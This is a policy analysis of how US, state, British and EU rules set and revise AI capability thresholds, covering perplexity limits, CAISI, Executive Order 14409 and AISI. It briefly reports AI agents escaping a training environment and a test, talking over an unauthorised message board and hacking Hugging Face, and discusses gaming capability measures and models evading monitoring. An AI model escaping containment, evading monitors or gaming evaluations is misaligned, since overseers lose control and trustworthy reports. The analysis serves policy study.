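President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An executive order can't repeal a state law; that would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Prabhakar and colleagues found that in mid-August 2026 the country still had no comprehensive federal AI statute, and that states supplied many of its binding rules. SB 53 had been in force since January.

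A federal statute could still end both reviews. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Offices in both states can also let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict.

California's Department of Technology must adopt a federal definition where it fits the purposes of SB 53. The department would struggle to take account of the cyber capability threshold under Executive Order 14409, because the federal government keeps that threshold classified.

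### Four ways to revise a threshold

California and New York both chose annual reports that advise their legislatures, the option that requires the least capacity to measure AI progress. A few people could write such a report from published evidence if they understood the evidence well enough to explain it to legislators. The report has no effect unless the legislature passes a bill.

An agency with the power to change the threshold can act faster, as the European Commission could under the AI Act. Such an agency needs specialists who can weigh conflicting estimates and defend a decision against legal challenge. It can work with rough figures because officials can allow for the figures' weaknesses. But it may leave the threshold unchanged, as the Commission has so far.

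Automatic adjustment changes a law's threshold without a new decision by officials. A law could, for example, set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used for the largest known training run. A threshold of this kind needs the most reliable measurement, because a wrong figure takes effect before any official can correct it. Someone would have to produce the figure on time, by a fixed method, for every developer. A fixed schedule, such as a fourfold increase every January, needs no measurement after the law passes, but it depends on a forecast.

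A legislature can also set a date on which the threshold expires unless legislators vote to renew it. They must then decide by that date, and the measuring agency must have its evidence ready. But if the whole law expires with the threshold, opponents can end the law just by blocking a vote. It would be safer to replace the old threshold with the agency's recommended one unless legislators chose another, so that a deadlock would not leave an outdated threshold in place.

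By early December 2026, none of the review clauses in the EU, Biden or state rules had led to a change in any threshold. California's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and New York's by 1 January 2028.

Before its law took effect, New York replaced its training-cost threshold with California's revenue test. The governor and the legislature agreed on the change through ordinary bargaining. They wanted to make the law clearer and bring it into line with California's, so the change had little to do with new evidence about AI progress.

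### How much can change between reviews

If a quantity doubles every T months, then over a review interval of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/T)

AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for hacking tasks, eight months and 4.7 months, give very different results:

| Time between reviews | Growth if T is 8 months | Growth if T is 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
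| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 3 years | 23 times | about 200 times |

Suppose the best model can complete one-hour hacking tasks at one review. A year later, the best model could complete tasks of nearly three hours on the slower estimate, or nearly six on the faster one.

A 200-fold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete could make it much less or much more than 200 times as dangerous. An increase from one minute to six probably matters little to a company defending its network, but an increase from one day to six might let a model finish an attack that it previously had to abandon. The danger also depends on how many people can use the model and whether defenders use similar models to fix flaws first.

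The formula also understates the delay if L covers only the time between reports, because a new threshold takes time to become law. Suppose California's department stops collecting evidence on 1 October 2026 and publishes its recommendations on 1 January 2027. SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature, and new Californian laws normally take effect the following January. A threshold based on those recommendations would apply from January 2028. If the threshold were replaced a year later, the evidence behind it would by then be 27 months old.

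Over 27 months, task length would grow about tenfold at the slower rate and 54-fold at the faster one. SB 53's threshold is set in compute, which has been growing four- to fivefold a year for leading models. At that rate, the largest training runs would grow 23- to 37-fold over the same period.

A legislature can also work backwards from the amount of growth it is willing to accept. To limit growth to a factor of g, it needs

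L = T × log₂(g)

Fourfold growth takes 16 months at the slower rate and 9.4 months at the faster one. In the California example, 15 months pass between the end of evidence-gathering and the new threshold taking effect. More frequent reports couldn't shorten that to 9.4 months. To do so, the state would need to pass urgent legislation, which requires a two-thirds vote, or let an agency change the threshold.

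Legislators could instead set the threshold based on where they expect the frontier to be when the law takes effect. The threshold would then depend on forecasts, and most forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of progress.

### OpenAI's proposal for moving limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released internal figures on how well the company's models predict text and argued that other companies should use the same metric.

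A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it hasn't seen. If the model gave the N tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For example, suppose a model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.5. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.92 for the second.

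*OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives approximate log-perplexities of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed newer model. These correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.7, a perplexity of about 2. He doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and he expects current methods of auditing models to become less effective. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they reach some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

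Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built on the idea eight days later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

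This is close to a rule that tracks trends, but it is voluntary. It includes an indicator and a duty, but Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They argued that limits must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI said it had lost ground to competitors in September, when it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent broke out of a closed training environment.

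Perplexity has advantages for a regulator. It improves when developers find better pretraining methods, which a compute threshold misses, and measuring it doesn't require people to time themselves on long tasks. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for limits of this kind in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

#### What perplexity leaves out

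Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but considered it inadequate as a limit on its own, partly because it measures only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that follows.

Kaplan supported this with data on OpenAI's models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

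Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, points out that pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over roughly the same period, the time horizons METR measures grew from minutes to hours. A regulator who watched only perplexity would have concluded in late 2025 that OpenAI had made almost no progress since 2023.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's score on Epoch's capabilities index from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was about 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

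On these figures, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. If five points on Epoch's index still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, horizons would double about every nine months even if no developer crossed the limit. The cap would need regular review, like any other threshold. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to closed models, particularly once a cap meant that developers could improve them only through later training and extra computing power at run time.

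Kaplan expects companies to respond in that way, by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit meant to make AI safer could push developers towards a more dangerous way of improving it.

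### Gaming a legal measure

Developers normally want their models to score well, but a legal limit on capability would give them a reason to make their models look weaker. That is much easier than making them look stronger, because a company can make a capable model fail a test but can't make a model solve problems beyond its ability on the day.

Perplexity is especially vulnerable to manipulation. Kaplan argues that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. A single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, however capable it is otherwise. An examiner would spot that quickly but might miss less obvious tricks.

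Perplexity scores can be misleading even when companies report them honestly, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of 1/4. The first treats the word as one token and has a perplexity of 4. The second splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, and has a perplexity of 2. The models predict the word equally well, but only the second would break a rule against perplexities below 3. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Testers can adjust the scores to remove the effect of these differences, as Ivanov did.

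A government that wanted to enforce a perplexity limit would have to calculate the scores itself, using recent text that the developer had never seen. It would need access to the pretrained model, which companies rarely release, and enough hardware to run it. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on his machine. Testers could also compare the pretrained model's perplexity with the finished model's abilities. If an unusually capable model had poor perplexity, the developer might have manipulated the score or used a lot of reinforcement learning, and testers would need the training records to tell which.

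The thresholds in California and New York are harder to evade this way, because both states count later training and combine the revenues of related companies. But their definitions don't mention the compute used to train a larger model that teaches a smaller one. A company could use a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to train one below that threshold, and might not have to publish a release report for the smaller model. The penalties are also low for large developers. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

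To address the weaknesses of perplexity, Kaplan proposes also tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would be harder for a developer to manipulate all at once, but also harder for a government to measure. Testing whether a model can evade monitoring requires access to the developer's monitoring systems or a realistic copy of them. Estimating how much AI speeds up research requires a developer's internal data. Anthropic gave METR such data voluntarily.

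## Wider access and fewer published results in the United States, 2025 to 2026

In 2026 the US government extended its agreements on testing unreleased models from two companies to five. Weeks later, officials told the government's testing centre to stop publishing evaluations. President Trump also ordered a secret threshold for models' hacking ability, to decide which ones the government would ask to examine before release.

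### The renaming of 2025

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had too often served as an excuse for censorship and regulation. According to the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would stay within NIST and act as the AI industry's main contact in government. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security, focusing on demonstrable risks such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of rival countries and look for backdoors in the rivals' models.

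One of the centre's new jobs is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This gives it a reason to prefer measurement results that make regulation look unnecessary.

Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw its core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. Both were partly right, because the centre kept testing American models but its best-known publications of the following year were about DeepSeek's models.

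### Agreements with five companies

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). All five companies had agreed to let the government test their models before and after release.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many it had published, but the number was evidently well below 40. The published ones included the two joint reports of 2024 and the two evaluations of DeepSeek. The total doesn't show how many unreleased models the centre had tested, because it includes tests done after release and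 may count several evaluations of the same model.

Access had improved. NIST reports that developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards for testing. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. That makes it easier to test for knowledge that only a few government experts can judge.

### Ten million dollars and no permanent director

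The centre took on the extra companies with no increase in funding. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. An Associated Press report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts this at about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI. If the centre paid engineers the $1 million a year that Thomas suggested for a private regulator, its entire budget would cover ten of them.

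Members of both parties in Congress want to spend more on the centre. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would give it a basis in law and $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. He proposed an amendment with that figure but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the committee in July that the centre would benefit from more resources, partly because experts in testing can easily earn more elsewhere. In November its allocation was still $10 million.

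The centre also kept losing directors. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, but he was out within days. The Washington Post reported that officials had asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic over the military's use of its models. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's milder account, that it had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. If the Post is right, the government has a recruitment problem that money won't solve, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to at the companies that build them.

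Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director of the centre. He was still doing both jobs in November.

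### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. It gave access only to a limited group of organisations, about 40 of them, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary government version of the same arrangement. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create it. Section 3 works as follows:

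1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, working with other offices, develop a classified process for testing the hacking ability of AI models.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets that description.
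4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's wording on the second step is loose. It directs the agencies to determine a threshold for designating models, then adds that the NSA's director makes "such a determination". On a narrow reading, the director sets only the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as also having the director decide whether to designate each model, and the order names nobody else to do so.

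The testing centre doesn't appear in Section 3. The agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director. Lutnick's 2025 mandate had given the centre the unclassified evaluations, so assigning classified work to an intelligence agency made some sense. But the order created a second group of testers without setting out how the two groups would divide the work.

The order has three of the four parts of a trend-tracking rule: an indicator, a body to measure it and a trigger. It lacks the fourth, a duty on developers, who can decline at every step. The agencies must "maintain" the benchmarking process, so they can presumably revise the threshold as models improve, but the order sets no review date and doesn't require anyone to announce a change. The order also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into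 computers would fall outside it.

Thirty days helps with fixing software but much less with foresight. At AISI's revised doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete grows by about 16% in 30 days. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days, and task length would grow by a little over half in that time.

The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer refuses to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers. The order provided no new funding.

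### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, the officials were worried that people could use models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies. Some people in the administration objected that the order assigned work the centre was already doing to a new group.

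The centre continued to publish some work after the pause began, so the pause was less complete than some later accounts suggest. It released an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with AISI; DualChem, a benchmark, with Scale AI; and draft guidance on methods for uplift studies. But the public has lost access to the centre's own results on the most capable American models, which a regulator following the frontier would need most.

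On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish again. In the letter, released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he argued that open findings help private researchers and companies build better tests, and that the reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and asked for publication only "to the extent possible". He did not ask for regulation. He learned of the pause from the newspaper report. In August members of Congress were still asking why the reports had stopped.

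### How voluntary the system is

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory system of licences, permits or advance clearance for AI models. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. 张's *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数* reports that the department lifted the controls at the end of June, once Lutnick was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans, and that CAISI had no central role in the episode.

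OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of trusted partners instead of the public, and said the government had asked it to do so. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a liberal think tank critical of the administration, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also describes a "de facto licensing regime". The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president can restrict a model in secret, without a published standard or a clear route to court. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

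The disclaimer prevents officials from treating Section 3 as a source of licensing power, but it doesn't affect their powers under other laws, including export controls. A developer deciding whether to volunteer would have to consider those powers. Both episodes came before the August framework, so the government was able to restrict models without the threshold it had ordered. It had evidence about particular models and a legal power to use, so it didn't need evidence of a trend.

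### The August framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an official said the work had met its deadline. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not release the document, the measures it uses or the date when testing would begin. On 4 August officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies.

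Public knowledge of the framework comes from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days, in a form as close to the finished product as possible, and officials from several agencies review it.

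Testing a nearly finished model avoids the trouble the institutes had with an early version of o1 in 2024, but it gives the government its information later. During the review, the developer would reportedly keep the model in a secure environment, log all access and limit its own employees' use of it. These restrictions would partly address the danger from models that companies use only internally, but they would also burden any volunteering company that relies on its newest model for research.

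Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Their developers complain that customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The gap also matters for security, because China's leading open-weight models are only months behind the American frontier and nobody can withdraw them after release.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook protecting the public can't work if only the companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a frontier AI bill, argued that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

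### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company's own controls should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports.

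The accord created no legal duties, though its text allows that a law might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he compared the accord to a constitution and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

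A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for carrying out the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is one of its four leaders. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the companies set up a self-regulatory body to write safety and security standards.

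Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Until they agree on these, each auditor may have to decide for itself what counts as adequate controls. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies were carrying out the accord, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News.

An auditor's finding that a company's controls work would reassure a regulator about that company but would not show how fast AI capability is growing. To measure that growth, the six auditors would have to use the same tests, repeat them and pool the results, and none of the published terms require this. The accord's signatories also differ from the companies that had agreed by May to government testing. Microsoft had a testing agreement but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it without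 having announced a testing agreement.

### Moving closer to the White House

On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By mid-October the testing centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

That month the administration was planning to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross at the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relies on a report by The Information, adds that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is unclear from these accounts how formal the arrangement is.

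There are practical reasons for the move. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions about AI. The centre had only an acting director, who also runs NIST, so nobody senior had the sole job of arguing for its findings. Supporters told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Kratsios had already publicly backed more resources for it. But Congress controls the centre's budget, and members of both parties were willing to increase it before the move.

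Critics fear that officials will soften the centre's findings to please the president or the companies. The three officials would report to Cairncross, who had helped to order the pause. No public evidence shows that officials have softened any findings, but outsiders would struggle to detect it because the centre no longer publishes the evaluations that might reveal it. By contrast, government researchers at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash cars into walls and publish the data, so a carmaker or a safety group can dispute a result.

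### The case for secrecy

A detailed account of what a model can do to a computer network would show an attacker which model to steal and which protections to break. Some tests also depend on information that the government can't disclose. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists classified intelligence among the federal government's advantages over any private company. A test based on a real weakness in a foreign or American system would become worthless or dangerous once it was public. Developers may also be more willing to hand over an unfinished model that lacks safeguards if they trust that their competitors won't see the results.

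One argument for hiding the threshold as well as the questions is that a developer can't precisely game a passing score it doesn't know.

These arguments are stronger for test questions and detailed results on unreleased models than for general findings. AISI keeps its hacking tasks private but publishes a doubling time for hacking ability, so an American legislator who wants a government estimate of how fast American models are improving at hacking can get one from Britain. The argument about gaming is also weaker because the order lets officials share their assessments with developers. A company that submitted several models could probably work out roughly where the threshold is, while the public would still not know it.

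### One official with two jobs

The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the benchmarks should be classified, but objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. If the director chose a poor test, the same office would apply it and then judge whether it had worked. The NSA also has interests of its own. Axios reported in April that the agency was using Mythos Preview, which would make it a customer for the kind of model it is supposed to assess.

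The federation proposes putting outside assessors between the developers and the government. The assessors would come from federally funded research centres such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud computing services. It acknowledges that the extra step would take time and money.

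These centres would be independent of the companies but less so of the government. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already pays for much of their work. They could still catch technical errors, such as a faulty test environment or a model that recognised the test, but they would be less likely to challenge a threshold that suited the department. The public would also have to trust their reports without being able to read them.

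The federation's other proposal is for NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish the qualifications for becoming a trusted partner. At present, outsiders can't tell why one hospital, bank or software company gets early access to a powerful model and another doesn't. Published criteria would let a rejected applicant object and would reveal nothing about the hacking tests.

### What outsiders cannot check

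A secret threshold is enough for a government that wants to respond to a particular model. The NSA can find that the model is dangerous, ask for 30 days and help companies fix their software before criminals get access. Following a trend requires comparing results over time, and here secrecy causes more trouble. Take five imaginary models tested in the spring and their successors tested in the autumn, on a test scored out of 100:

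| Case | Scores | Threshold | Covered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 40, 50, 55, 62, 70 | 60 | 2 |
| Autumn, models improve | 50, 60, 65, 72, 80 | 60 | 4 |
| Autumn, only the threshold changes | 40, 50, 55, 62, 70 | 50 | 4 |
| Autumn, models improve and the threshold rises | 50, 60, 65, 72, 80 | 70 | 2 |

The government doesn't publish the number of covered models. Outsiders see only that some releases are late or limited, which could also happen because a product wasn't ready or a company had angered the administration. Even if outsiders learned that the number had doubled, they could not tell whether AI had improved or the NSA had become more cautious. If the number stayed at two, real progress might have gone unnoticed.

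Legislators need this information to decide whether the voluntary system is working and how much to spend on it. Several senators have written to the administration to ask what the framework contains. Classified briefings could answer some of their questions, but members couldn't repeat the answers when debating a bill in public. State officials, including those reviewing California's SB 53, are in a worse position because they can't compare their thresholds with a secret one.

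Secrecy would also make it harder to turn the voluntary scheme into law. A company can't plan for a duty if it doesn't know when the duty begins, and a court would struggle to decide whether officials had applied the threshold fairly. Executive Order 14409 avoids the problem because it imposes no duty and expressly creates no right to sue.

The government could release some information without exposing its tests. It could publish a quarterly count of models above the threshold, when the NSA changed the threshold or the questions, and the direction of each change. It could also give a rough doubling time, as AISI does. Outsiders would still have to trust the NSA's scores, but they could distinguish a change in the models from a change in the rule.

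## Voluntary or compulsory access in Britain and the European Union, 2026

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI had no legal right to the models, so it could only wait. The European Commission had gained powers in August to demand access to models and fine developers that refused, but it had far fewer people than AISI who could test models.

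### AISI's position in 2026

AISI is a research organisation inside the British government, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, and with attracting top technical people despite paying less than private companies. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use AISI's free testing software, Inspect. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

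The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The last Spending Review had provided £200 million. The announcement gives no separate figure for AISI, so its share of the new money is unclear.

No law requires developers to show AISI anything. In 2024 the Commons science committee wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators proved to lack the powers they needed (Computer Weekly, *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*). In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute went further and called for a dedicated AI regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. According to MLex's *UK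 AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute praised AISI's technical ability but found its work disconnected from regulatory action.

### The American request

Politico reported the White House's request on 24 September. Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies".

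On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind, a story also carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British government announced that AISI was testing the latest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the real gap may have been longer or shorter.

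Anthropic's cooperation may already have been weakening. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time within a month that the company had declined to submit a model. Meanwhile, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on governments to "pace the frontier".

AISI's automated tests take one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, and deeper tests take longer. If a developer finishes a model three weeks before launch, a 17-day wait leaves testers four days, which is too short for even the automated tests. An American review under Executive Order 14409 can last 30 days. If AISI always had to wait for a full 30-day review, developers would need to finish their models about six weeks before launch to leave time for the automated tests alone.

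A British access law might not have ended the wait. OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced a legal duty in Britain and a contrary request from the US government, which had used export controls against Anthropic's models in June. Britain could have threatened fines or exclusion from its market, but the US government could have threatened more. Still, the White House had only made a request, and a company that wanted to cooperate with AISI could have cited the British law as a reason to decline the request. The law would have made a bigger difference in early 2024, when several companies had not shared their models and no foreign government was objecting.

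### The Commons committee's report

Pressure for legislation had grown since July, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask what companies had to report after such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs another committee, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

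On 13 October, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later it published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

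The committee called AISI's work invaluable, but concluded that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to models nor disclosure of incidents. It also doesn't guarantee that anything will happen when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The report identifies ten gaps in British policy and makes recommendations on each:

1. no definition of acceptable harm, and no risk thresholds
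2. no statutory power to obtain models
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims
4. too few controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
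9. inadequate liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

The lack of thresholds matters most for a rule that tracks trends. AISI can estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, but British law doesn't specify what length is too long. The committee wants the government, advised by researchers and answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. If it did, AISI's measurements, which can now only inform ministers, could trigger a duty.

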